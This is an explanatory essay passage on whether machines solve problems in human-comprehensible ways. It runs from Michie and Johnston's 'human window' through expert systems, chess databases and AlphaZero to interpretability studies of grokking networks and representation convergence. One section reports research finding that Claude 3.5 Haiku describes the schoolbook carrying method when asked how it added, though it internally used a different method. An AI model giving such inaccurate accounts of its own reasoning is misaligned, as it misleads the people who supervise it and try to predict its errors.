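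They were not consistent about this. The next chapter of the book has the sweeping claim that the machines we build must think as humans do, which would rule out the black-box scheduler. The boundary between tasks is also hard to draw. One of their examples of a dangerous black box was the American plan for air traffic control, which relied on powerful scheduling computations. Lives depend on scheduling in some settings but not in others, so an authority would have to classify each use of a program separately, and reclassify it whenever people began to depend on it more.

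### Rivals, intuitive experts and inherited mistakes

A company that keeps its methods comprehensible may lose business to one that doesn't. Michie and Johnston saw this danger, since the machine they feared most was one that economic pressure had made efficient and inscrutable. They had some reason to hope that customers would resist, because doctors used one opaque program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain only under pressure from their superiors. Michie and Johnston contrasted it with Mycin, a medical expert system that could answer questions about how it had reached a conclusion. But Slatter cites Mycin as a technical success that its intended users never accepted for daily work, so the ability to explain its conclusions was evidently not enough to sell a program.

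Certification is a better reply because it puts every competitor under the same constraint. If only one car maker fitted quieter exhausts, it would bear a cost that its rivals avoided, and a law on noise removes that disadvantage. But an inspector can measure noise with a meter, and Michie and Johnston proposed no test for impenetrable complexity. Certification is even harder to apply to their air-defence example, because the competitor is a foreign state that no domestic authority can inspect.

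The engineer could also point out that people already trust experts who can't explain themselves. Alen Shapiro, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh in association with one of Michie's projects, gave an example in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). A chemical company that hires a mass spectroscopist pays for his ability to interpret spectra, and he need not be able to explain how he does it. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) borrowed another example from the psychologist M. I. Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard, and often has to imagine typing a letter to locate it.

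One answer is that we have other ways to judge people. Michie and Johnston observed that it isn't hard to tell when a policeman directing traffic is drunk or mad. We can see the signs without following his reasoning, but a computer that has gone wrong may show no signs we recognise.

Michie called his second answer "superarticulacy". A program can infer rules from a record of an expert's decisions, then use those rules to justify its own decisions more fully than the expert could. The expert's brain may not use the same rules, but a supervisor needs to know how the program decides, and a trace of the rules it applied shows this. Slatter noted that human experts may instead explain their decisions with stories they make up afterwards. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for a better explanation from a machine than from an expert, if the machine can easily provide one.

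A third objection is that human methods bring human errors. Slatter pointed out that people forget and misremember things, that they have trouble with negation and probability, and that experts disagree with one another and with themselves. He could not see how a system modelled purely on an expert, weaknesses included, could improve on that expert.

This objection defeats the claim that machines must think as people do, but a method can be comprehensible without being one that people use. Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky demonstrated this on a fairly simple task with a program for diagnosing soya bean diseases. Rules that a computer had induced from examples gave better diagnoses than rules derived from an expert. According to Shapiro, specialists could also understand the induced rules and check them in their heads, although he called the rules' transparency reasonable but not ideal.

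### The dispute over cognitive emulation

Builders of expert systems debated a closely related question: whether to model a system on the thinking of human experts, a strategy called cognitive emulation. Slatter reviewed the arguments and rejected both extremes. He thought some emulation was unavoidable because the knowledge in an expert system normally comes from an expert. He thought copying everything was undesirable because of the weaknesses he had listed, and because many systems had to combine the knowledge of several specialists, whose ways of thinking cannot be meaningfully averaged.

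He compared twelve common features of expert systems with findings from psychology and found that many were implausible as models of how experts think. For example, human working memory holds only a few items, while an expert system's working memory has no comparable limit. A designer who added one for realism would risk losing valuable facts, and users might think the decision perverse. Michie and Johnston had defined the human window partly by the scale of human memory, so this example counts against reading their definition literally. A program can hold hundreds of facts and still be easy to follow if each step uses only a few of them.

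Slatter ended with a rule for when designers should emulate human mental processes. They should do so only if existing formal techniques cannot meet all the major requirements of the application. They must also have identified a relevant mental process that psychologists understand and have modelled on a computer, and must have tools that embody it or the resources to build them. Even then, if emulation would seriously compromise another objective such as efficiency, they should use it only when no other technique can solve the problem. Understandability was one of the five design objectives Slatter recognised, alongside efficiency, modifiability, simplicity and correctness.

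His rule is almost the opposite of Michie and Johnston's. They wanted designers to sacrifice performance for transparency in important tasks, while he allowed a serious sacrifice of performance only for problems that could not be solved any other way. He judged that conditions at the time favored only highly selective use of emulation in commercial work. He expected this to change as systems grew to hold millions of facts and took on tasks like design, because human minds could manage such tasks and formal techniques had not yet done so.

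### From Quinlan's trees to structured induction

Expert systems had a more immediate problem, which was the cost of getting knowledge out of experts. Shapiro reported that builders who interviewed specialists considered one working rule per person per day adequate progress. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 avoided the interviews by learning from examples. It represents each example as a list of features and a class, such as a chess position described by a few yes-or-no facts and marked as won or not won. It then works as follows:

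1. It takes a small working set of examples.
2. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features, that classifies this set correctly.
3. It checks the tree against all the other examples.
4. It adds some of the exceptions to the working set and builds a new tree, and it repeats this until it finds no more exceptions.

Shapiro applied the method to the ending of king and pawn against king and rook, with the white pawn one step from becoming a queen and White to move. This ending has 209,718 legal positions. The features that he and his chess experts had chosen reduced these to 3,196 different descriptions, and only 175 examples were needed to produce a tree that classified every position correctly. Quinlan's own chess trees ran five times as efficiently as the best programs written by people.

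Each test in such a tree is easy to understand, but a person who follows one branch to the end has a list of answers and no idea what they mean together. ID3 searches for a tree that sorts the examples correctly, and nothing in the method groups the tests by the chess ideas they belong to. Shapiro called this a drawback of computer induction up to that time, which had produced machine-oriented rules that were opaque to the user. Quinlan's work therefore supports the engineer's prediction, since an efficient method had departed from human concepts even though people had chosen the features it used.

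Shapiro's remedy, structured induction, was to divide the problem before the computer learned anything. A chess expert first breaks the main question into subproblems that he can name, and those into smaller ones where necessary. He then teaches the program one subproblem at a time by supplying examples, looking at the tree it produces and correcting its mistakes with more examples. Once a subproblem has a satisfactory tree, its answer becomes a single feature in the tree one level up. For the rook ending, Shapiro arrived at nine subproblems on four levels. They were questions that players recognise, such as whether Black can threaten checkmate, attack two things at once or give a check that delays the pawn.

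He called a solution "brain-compatible" if a person could both understand it and check it by applying it mentally to any position. This is close to Michie's 1982 definition of the human window, which has separate tests for understanding and execution. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples, and Shapiro checked the results against a complete database. The finished rules classified every position correctly. The chess masters Shapiro consulted had thought that nobody could write a complete set of rules for the ending, and he had known of no way to program it except by listing all the positions.

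Requiring comprehensibility in this ending did not reduce accuracy, but it did take human effort. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie acknowledged that human experts still had to invent the subproblems and basic features in every expert system. This is a problem for the economic premise of 1984. If machines get cheaper and people do not, methods that use expert time, whether to save computing or to gain clarity, get relatively more expensive every year.

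The comparison with interviewing was much more favourable. Michie claimed that commercial users of structured induction routinely produced more than 100 lines of installed code per programmer per day. He cited a system of over 30,000 rules that the company Brainware had installed for Siemens. Interviewers collecting one rule per working day would have needed more than a century. Michie made these claims in an article defending his field against a famous critic, and he gave no measurements of how well the people at Siemens understood the rules.

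### Machines that propose concepts

Stephen Muggleton tried to automate the remaining human work with two programs, DUCE and its successor CIGOL. Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduced part of a session in which CIGOL learned which positions with two kings and a rook are illegal. The user entered two examples, both with the rook on h1. The white king was on c4 and the black king on d5 in the first, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 is illegal. The user rejected this because kings on neighbouring files can be far apart. CIGOL then proposed a new relation, temporarily named p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. When it prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

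This procedure makes comprehensibility a hard constraint during learning, because no new concept enters the program until a person has recognised it. When a later version accepted every proposal automatically, incorrect generalisations usually entered the program. Human judgement was therefore improving the program's accuracy as well as its readability, which a simple trade-off between the two doesn't account for. But naming a concept is an easy test to pass, because a user can label a relation without being able to use it.

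In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to improve its performance on new data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study those symbols then perform the task better than they would after studying the data alone. An unreadable decision tree can meet the strong criterion, since it consists of symbols, but it doesn't meet the ultra-strong one unless studying it improves people's performance. The ultra-strong criterion let researchers measure comprehensibility by how well people performed, though they did not run full trials until decades later.

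### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft's study of a chess ending shows how much an expert could learn from a machine's data without such help. Roycroft edited a magazine on endgames and was a leading authority on them, but he was not a master player. Kopec and Niblett had earlier used a complete database to test him on the won positions of king and rook against king and knight, and he had made no errors. He then chose a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and knight. Experts had believed since 1851 that the knight's side could usually draw by reaching a certain fortress near a corner. In 1983 Thompson's new database of some 250 million positions showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, although it can take 66 moves.

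*Expert against Oracle* (1988), the paper that Roycroft wrote about the study and that Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report, describes the first part. From October 1984 to January 1985 he prepared without access to the database, apart from some data already extracted from it, which included a dozen solutions of maximum length. He divided the win into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop.
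2. White drives the black king out of the centre and into the fortress.
3. White forces it out again.
4. White prevents it from setting up the same fortress in another corner.
5. White wins the knight.

The fourth phase took more than twenty moves, and Roycroft found parts of it slow and mysterious.

In the spring of 1985 he played the side with the bishops against the database from ten won positions. He could analyse on a second board, and there was no fifty-move limit. He won eight and gave up on the other two after about 70 moves each. The shortest possible wins from the ten positions would have taken 38 per cent as many moves as he played. In a second part of the study, he was to have unlimited access to the database before another test. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had not mastered the whole ending but had achieved at least partial mastery.

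Roycroft only partly mastered the ending, but his five phases let him win most of the time in an ending that the textbooks called a draw. An imperfect description in human concepts was therefore good enough for practical purposes. He fell short mainly in speed, which matters for some tasks, and under the ordinary fifty-move rule it could turn a win into a draw. The study also had only one subject, who had exceptional knowledge and several months to spare.

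Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to queen against two bishops, an ending they thought would be even less accessible. Roycroft sent thirteen masters and endgame specialists a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One saw no special phases. Another divided the win into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, but added that in translating the computer's play for humans "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" He also thought that players didn't need the shortest win, only some organised procedure.

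The two sets of phases share no boundaries. This suggests that the masters were imposing an order on the moves, although three replies about a single game aren't enough to be sure. An invented phase could still be useful for teaching, as the third master recognised, but it would not faithfully explain the database's moves.

Michie (1989) conceded part of the point in an address in Edmonton, Canada, just after the world computer chess championship there. He acknowledged that machine strategies are not necessarily explainable and that there are limits to the solutions people can grasp, and he extended the problem from chess to predicting protein structure. In 1984 he and Johnston had told designers to restructure programs until people could follow them, which assumes that a comprehensible program for the task exists. If none does, designers can't build anything that meets a strict requirement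 that people can follow the program. Society might accept that for an air-defence system and leave the decision to an officer. It would be much harder to accept for a protein if no person could work out its structure by any method and a chemist could test the machine's answer in a laboratory.

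## Machines that found their own methods, 1997 to 2026

In 1984, Michie and Johnston accepted that efficient machines would solve problems in unfamiliar ways, but they had little more than a few chess programs as evidence. Later programs taught themselves, and researchers learned to examine the inner workings of some of them, so there is now much better evidence for and against the prediction.

### Deep Blue and the bitter lesson

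In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York by 3½ points to 2½. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces its design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, while the chess masters de Groot studied considered perhaps thirty in all before choosing a move.

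In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward), generalized from cases like this one. He claimed that general methods that exploit computation are in the end the most effective, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years they have far more computing power, and a method that can use it overtakes one that relies on what its designers knew. Most computer chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and according to *The Bitter Lesson* they were dismayed by Deep Blue's deep search.

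Deep Blue fits Sutton's claim less well than later programs do, because people had written a good deal of chess knowledge into its evaluation function. Still, it beat the best human player with some knowledge and an enormous search, which programs with more knowledge and less search had not done.

Michie and Johnston had started from the same falling prices and reached a different conclusion, that people could use the extra computing power for comprehensible programs. The two positions are compatible, because Sutton was predicting which programs would perform best, while Michie and Johnston were recommending what to do with cheaper machines. Sutton also recommended that researchers stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry and build in only general methods for discovering such things. But this is advice for people who want the most capable system. Someone who accepts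 it has good reason to expect that a team which insists on human concepts will fall behind, but must still decide whether that matters for an air-defence computer.

Sutton's essay also doesn't settle whether the engineer's prediction is right. It is about what people build into a program by hand, and a program that starts with no human concepts might still discover them on its own.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, apply a milder version of the engineer's case to language models. They challenge the assumption that human-like approaches are best. For example, most language models read text in pieces that roughly match words and parts of words, which makes them sensitive to spelling mistakes and less efficient in some languages than in others. Models that read raw bytes have shown promise in avoiding both problems. Ibrahim and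 Cheng recommend pursuing human-like approaches alongside others, since human-like methods have often worked well.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero played

Deep Blue's kind of search did not work well in Go, where programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of checking every move. The company DeepMind combined this method with neural networks in AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one in Seoul. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo also beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017.

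Plaat reports that commentators called AlphaGo's style refreshing and described a few very surprising moves as beautiful and creative. The most famous was its 37th move in the second game against Lee. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Unlike the defence that baffled the chess masters in Toronto in 1977, these surprising moves were ones that Go players could study and borrow from, and many have done so. The rest of AlphaGo's play is weak evidence that machines naturally come to play like people, because its networks first learned from records of human games.

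AlphaZero, its successor, had no such records. It began with a randomly initialised network and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In a thousand-game chess match that DeepMind published in 2018, it beat the leading program Stockfish by 155 wins to 6 and drew the rest. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains how it learned. For any position, the network estimates the likely result and gives each move a probability. During training, a search of 800 simulated lines uses these estimates to choose a move, usually a better one than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

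AlphaZero quickly reached much of standard opening theory this way. Between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 of its million training steps, it came to put 80 per cent of its probability on four standard replies to the advance of the king's pawn, out of twenty legal ones. But it took a different route from people. The team measured the variety of White's first moves in bits, and AlphaZero started at 4.32, which means all twenty moves were equally likely, and narrowed to about 3. In recorded human games the variety grew, from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everybody opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.

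The team also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared how each version replied to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Two versions chose the Berlin defence about 90 per cent of the time. The other two chose an older pawn move nearly as often. Human players had long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, made it fashionable. Chess theorists see little difference between the two replies, so AlphaZero's choice here depended on chance, and it would be wrong to treat either preference as the way machines play.

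Kramnik, a member of the team, also looked at games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero, and could easily see what the later ones had learned. After 32,000 training steps, AlphaZero had a solid grasp of what the pieces were worth, which it lacked at 16,000, and at 64,000 it was better at judging when a king was safe. Kramnik reached these conclusions before he saw the team's measurements, which broadly matched them. So an expert could describe much of AlphaZero's progress in ordinary chess terms, at least for the first eighth of its training.

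### A network that adds by turning round a circle

Researchers have had to turn to much smaller tasks to see a machine's own method in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which is 7 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 7. The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums in training.

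A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network received each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so it had no digits to add or carry. The team worked out that it had learned the following procedure:

1. Turn each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the angles of the two inputs, a and b, with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
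3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The third step works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens exactly when c is the right answer.

For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the angles for 100 and 20 are 140.2° and 172.0°, without full turns. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.7680)(−0.9904) − (0.6404)(0.1386) = 0.672, and its sine is (0.6404)(−0.9904) + (−0.7680)(0.1386) = −0.741. These are also the cosine and sine of the angle for 7, so the answer 7 scores 0.672² + 0.741² = 1.

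One value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, the angle for 15 is only about 3° away from the angle for 7. The other values of k separate the two, as the table shows. (It gives all five equal weight, which the real network does not.)

| k | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
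| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The team tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. When they removed any one of the five frequencies, performance got much worse. When they removed almost everything except those five, the network's loss (a measure of error) fell by 70 per cent. The network was therefore relying on the five frequencies to produce its answers, and the rest was noise that made them slightly worse.

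For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the sums it had seen, which is look-up. It then built the circle method alongside the memorised answers, and from about pass 9,400 it shed those answers and began to get unseen sums right. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, caused the switch. The memorised solution needed larger weights than the circle method, so the penalty discouraged storing answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network never switched. This is the engineer's argument on a small scale, in that the relative penalties on the two methods determined which one the network used.

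Nobody would choose to add this way with pencil and paper, so the prediction of divergence holds here. But anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow the procedure and carry it out with a calculator. The hard part was finding it, since the team needed a lot of manual work to extract it from a single-layer network. They warned that their measures applied only to small networks on one task.

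Later work has asked whether other networks find the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different mechanisms networks learn for this task. Earlier findings had suggested otherwise, since different training settings produced different mechanisms and a simpler type of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

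Multiplication seemed much less orderly. Researchers looked for a few clear frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, but found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed this to the analysis, which had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, the pattern became simple. The network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. For example, the successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third in this list. Adding their positions gives five, and the fifth entry is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7.

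For centuries, engineers used the same principle to multiply with slide rules and tables of logarithms. The method looked alien because of how it was examined, but it was close to one people had used. This should make anyone cautious about calling a network's method incomprehensible, though it doesn't help the person who has to supervise the network before somebody finds the right tool to examine it.

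### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and the method it describes

Language models learn from human text, but they do not always add the way textbooks teach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other determines its last digit using stored combinations of digits. For example, one internal feature becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5.

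The model then combines the two results. Suppose the rough path places the sum somewhere from 88 to 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

When a user asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method. It writes that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. Anthropic suggested that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them.

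The schoolbook description is a good argument for the answer, since anyone who follows it can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is not a faithful explanation because it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer. It is enough for checking a single sum, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. They would look for forgotten carries, whereas a method that combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit seems more likely to give an answer that is wrong by ten.

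Michie's superarticulacy relied on the program displaying the rules it had applied. A language model's description of its own method, however fluent, is not guaranteed to match the method it used. The researchers found the real method by examining the model's internal computation, and Anthropic acknowledged that its technique reveals only part of that computation. The study also covers only simple sums in one model from 2025, so it shows that a model's explanation can differ from its method, but not how often this happens.

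### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero to test the opposite possibility, that machines arrive at human concepts unaided. They chose it because networks trained on human text or labels may copy our concepts, and AlphaZero was trained on neither.

They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written down what they thought mattered, such as the mobility of the pieces or the safety of the king. AlphaZero's network has twenty layers, and each one turns a position into 16,384 numbers. For each layer and concept, the team looked for a weighted sum of a small share of these numbers that would predict the concept's value. They fitted the weights on as many as 100,000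 positions from human games and, for concepts with a continuous scale, tested them on 30,000 others. The score for these concepts was

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The predictor must be a simple weighted sum, because a more powerful one could have computed the concept on its own from the position.

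Researchers used the activity inside AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. After 64,000 training steps, these predictions scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. The researchers could also predict with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which means the network looks at least one move ahead even without its search. Separately, they estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's expected result, and the values settled close to those that beginners learn from books.

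The match was incomplete. Some concepts scored close to zero throughout training, and many of the hard ones involved pawns. The team also examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The concepts probably differ here because the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that the search will find anyway. AlphaZero's network has to take more account of such captures.

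These results show that the information is present in a readily usable form, but they do not show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. The weighted sum might be detecting something else that tends to occur with the human concept. The team stressed that their method measures correlation and that testing for causes would be difficult, because changing one feature of a chess position usually changes others. They also studied the network without the search, and a full explanation of a move would have to include hundreds of simulated lines as well as any familiar concepts in the network.

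AlphaZero's knowledge also goes beyond human knowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) analysed its games and found features absent from human games, which the researchers then tried to teach to grandmasters. The two findings are compatible, because a system can contain most of what people know about chess and much that they don't.

### The case for convergence in general

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that convergence is a general tendency. A neural network represents each input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. Similar inputs lie close together. Under the hypothesis, networks arrange these points in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, in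 which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and words are shadows of the same reality, which networks can recover from either.

The team suggested three pressures in this direction: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave a proof for an idealised case. Some learning methods make the similarity of two observations, x and y, approach their pointwise mutual information, log(P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))), which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one text, these frequencies are the same for pictures and texts, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on texts end up with the same similarities. In the team's real-world example,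 the patterns in which colours occur together in images, and colour words in text, both yield roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured convergence between vision and language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, it compared the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model with the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. Two shared neighbours out of ten would count as 0.2, and the score is the average over all pairs. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

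Several studies in 2026 have tried to settle this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some scores rise with network size even without real agreement. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures of the overall arrangement but survived in measures of nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the way the correction handles a network's many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question.

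Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised a more damaging problem about the neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have only one other car to match, so both models are bound to choose it. With millions of pairs, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between text and image models also held up when the team enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection. Text and image models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The paper also found that recent language models no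 longer follow the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

The original team had anticipated part of this, noting that a picture cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that the proof fails when pictures and texts carry different information. Researchers still disagree about convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and recommends testing what representations do in a task.

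The engineer's prediction depends most on whether models that represent their inputs alike also reason alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that they do not reason alike. The similarity was concentrated in how the models process their input, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random, untrained weights were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. Agreement between machines would help a human supervisor only if people saw the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues cited evidence that networks resemble brains, but they admitted that developers often set out to imitate people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations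 even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Which tasks and training favour divergence

Machines' methods differ most from people's where a task is narrow, its rules are exact, and the machine can easily use a resource that people lack. Endgame tables, Deep Blue's search and the circle method are examples. Huh and colleagues excluded such cases from their hypothesis, because a system built for one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world.

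AlphaZero was also narrow, since each trained network played a single game, yet it acquired many human concepts. Unlike Thompson's table, it could not store an answer for every position. Like a human player, it had to evaluate positions it had never seen, so it needed features that apply to many of them. Where a machine has to generalise and people have already found the features that matter, their concepts are likely to overlap somewhat.

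Whether a self-taught machine discovers a human concept also depends on what the concept is for. A queen is worth more than a rook because of the rules of chess, so knowing this helps any player. The advice to keep the rook beside the king is partly a safeguard for people who cannot calculate every fork, so a self-taught machine would probably discover it less reliably. This is an inference from a few chess studies, and nobody has tested it across many tasks.

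A model trained on human text learns our vocabulary and our explanations, but the Claude study found that it can still use methods of its own. The engineer's claim that a machine's way "is bound to be different" is therefore too strong for concepts and closer to the truth for procedures. A supervisor may find this combination harder to deal with than Thompson's table, which came with no explanation at all, because the model can describe an unfamiliar procedure in familiar words.

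## Experiments on people learning from machines, 2018 to 2026

In their reply to the engineer, Michie and Johnston assume that people can use at least some effective machine methods once somebody has put those methods into a suitable form. Michie's ultra-strong criterion of 1988 can be used to test this assumption, but for almost thirty years nobody reported a trial that applied it.

### A rule that students could use but not find

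Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They defined a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the average accuracy with which those people classify new cases after briefly studying the program. A machine M meets Michie's criterion if a group S is more accurate after studying the program M learned from a set of examples E than after studying the examples themselves, that is, if C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

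The participants were 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who knew Prolog, a language in which programmers write facts and rules in logic. In the task's imaginary chemistry laboratory, two reactions, q1 and q2, turned some substances into others. The students saw a list of these reactions and test results for ten pairs of substances. In five pairs, the change from the first substance to the second gave off energy, and in the other five it did not. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, had produced four rules from this information. Under these rules, the change from X to Y gives off energy if two reactions in a row turn X into Y, and not otherwise. Each rule covers one combination of reactions, such as q1 followed by q2. For example, the change from ac to an gives off energy because q2 turns ac into ag and q1 turns ag into an. The change from ad to ai does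 not, because it takes only one step, q1.

Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rule themselves, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a set of questions about the substances, then 5.24 on an equivalent set after seeing Metagol's rules. Practice could explain some of that gain, but a second group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33 at their first attempt. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

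The rule is the relation between grandparent and grandchild in disguise, which the team chose because it would be hard to spot and easy to state. The students could also already read the language it was written in. They would presumably have done just as well if a chemist had written the rules, so the trial doesn't show how often a machine's method can take such a convenient form. But it does show that some methods are hard for people to find and easy for them to use, and the 1984 reply depends on such methods existing.

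In an earlier experiment for the same paper, 78 students answered questions about short programs that defined family relationships. Some saw programs that used the words "mother" and "father", and others saw the same programs with q1 and q2 instead. Average scores were higher with the familiar words for all four relationships, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The team also asked the students to name each relationship. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Students who could name a concept were usually also better at using it, and this gives some support to Muggleton's older program CIGOL, which relied on users to recognise and name new concepts.

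Shortening a program did little to improve scores. Adding the idea of "parent" cut the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but it improved scores only in the most difficult version of the task, and the effect there was marginal.

### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, proposed a version of Michie's human window with two numerical bounds, which they called the "cognitive window". They measured the effect of an explanation by subtraction:

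E_ex = C_ex − C

C_ex is the accuracy of people who studied an explanation of the machine's rules, and C is the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. E_ex is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm.

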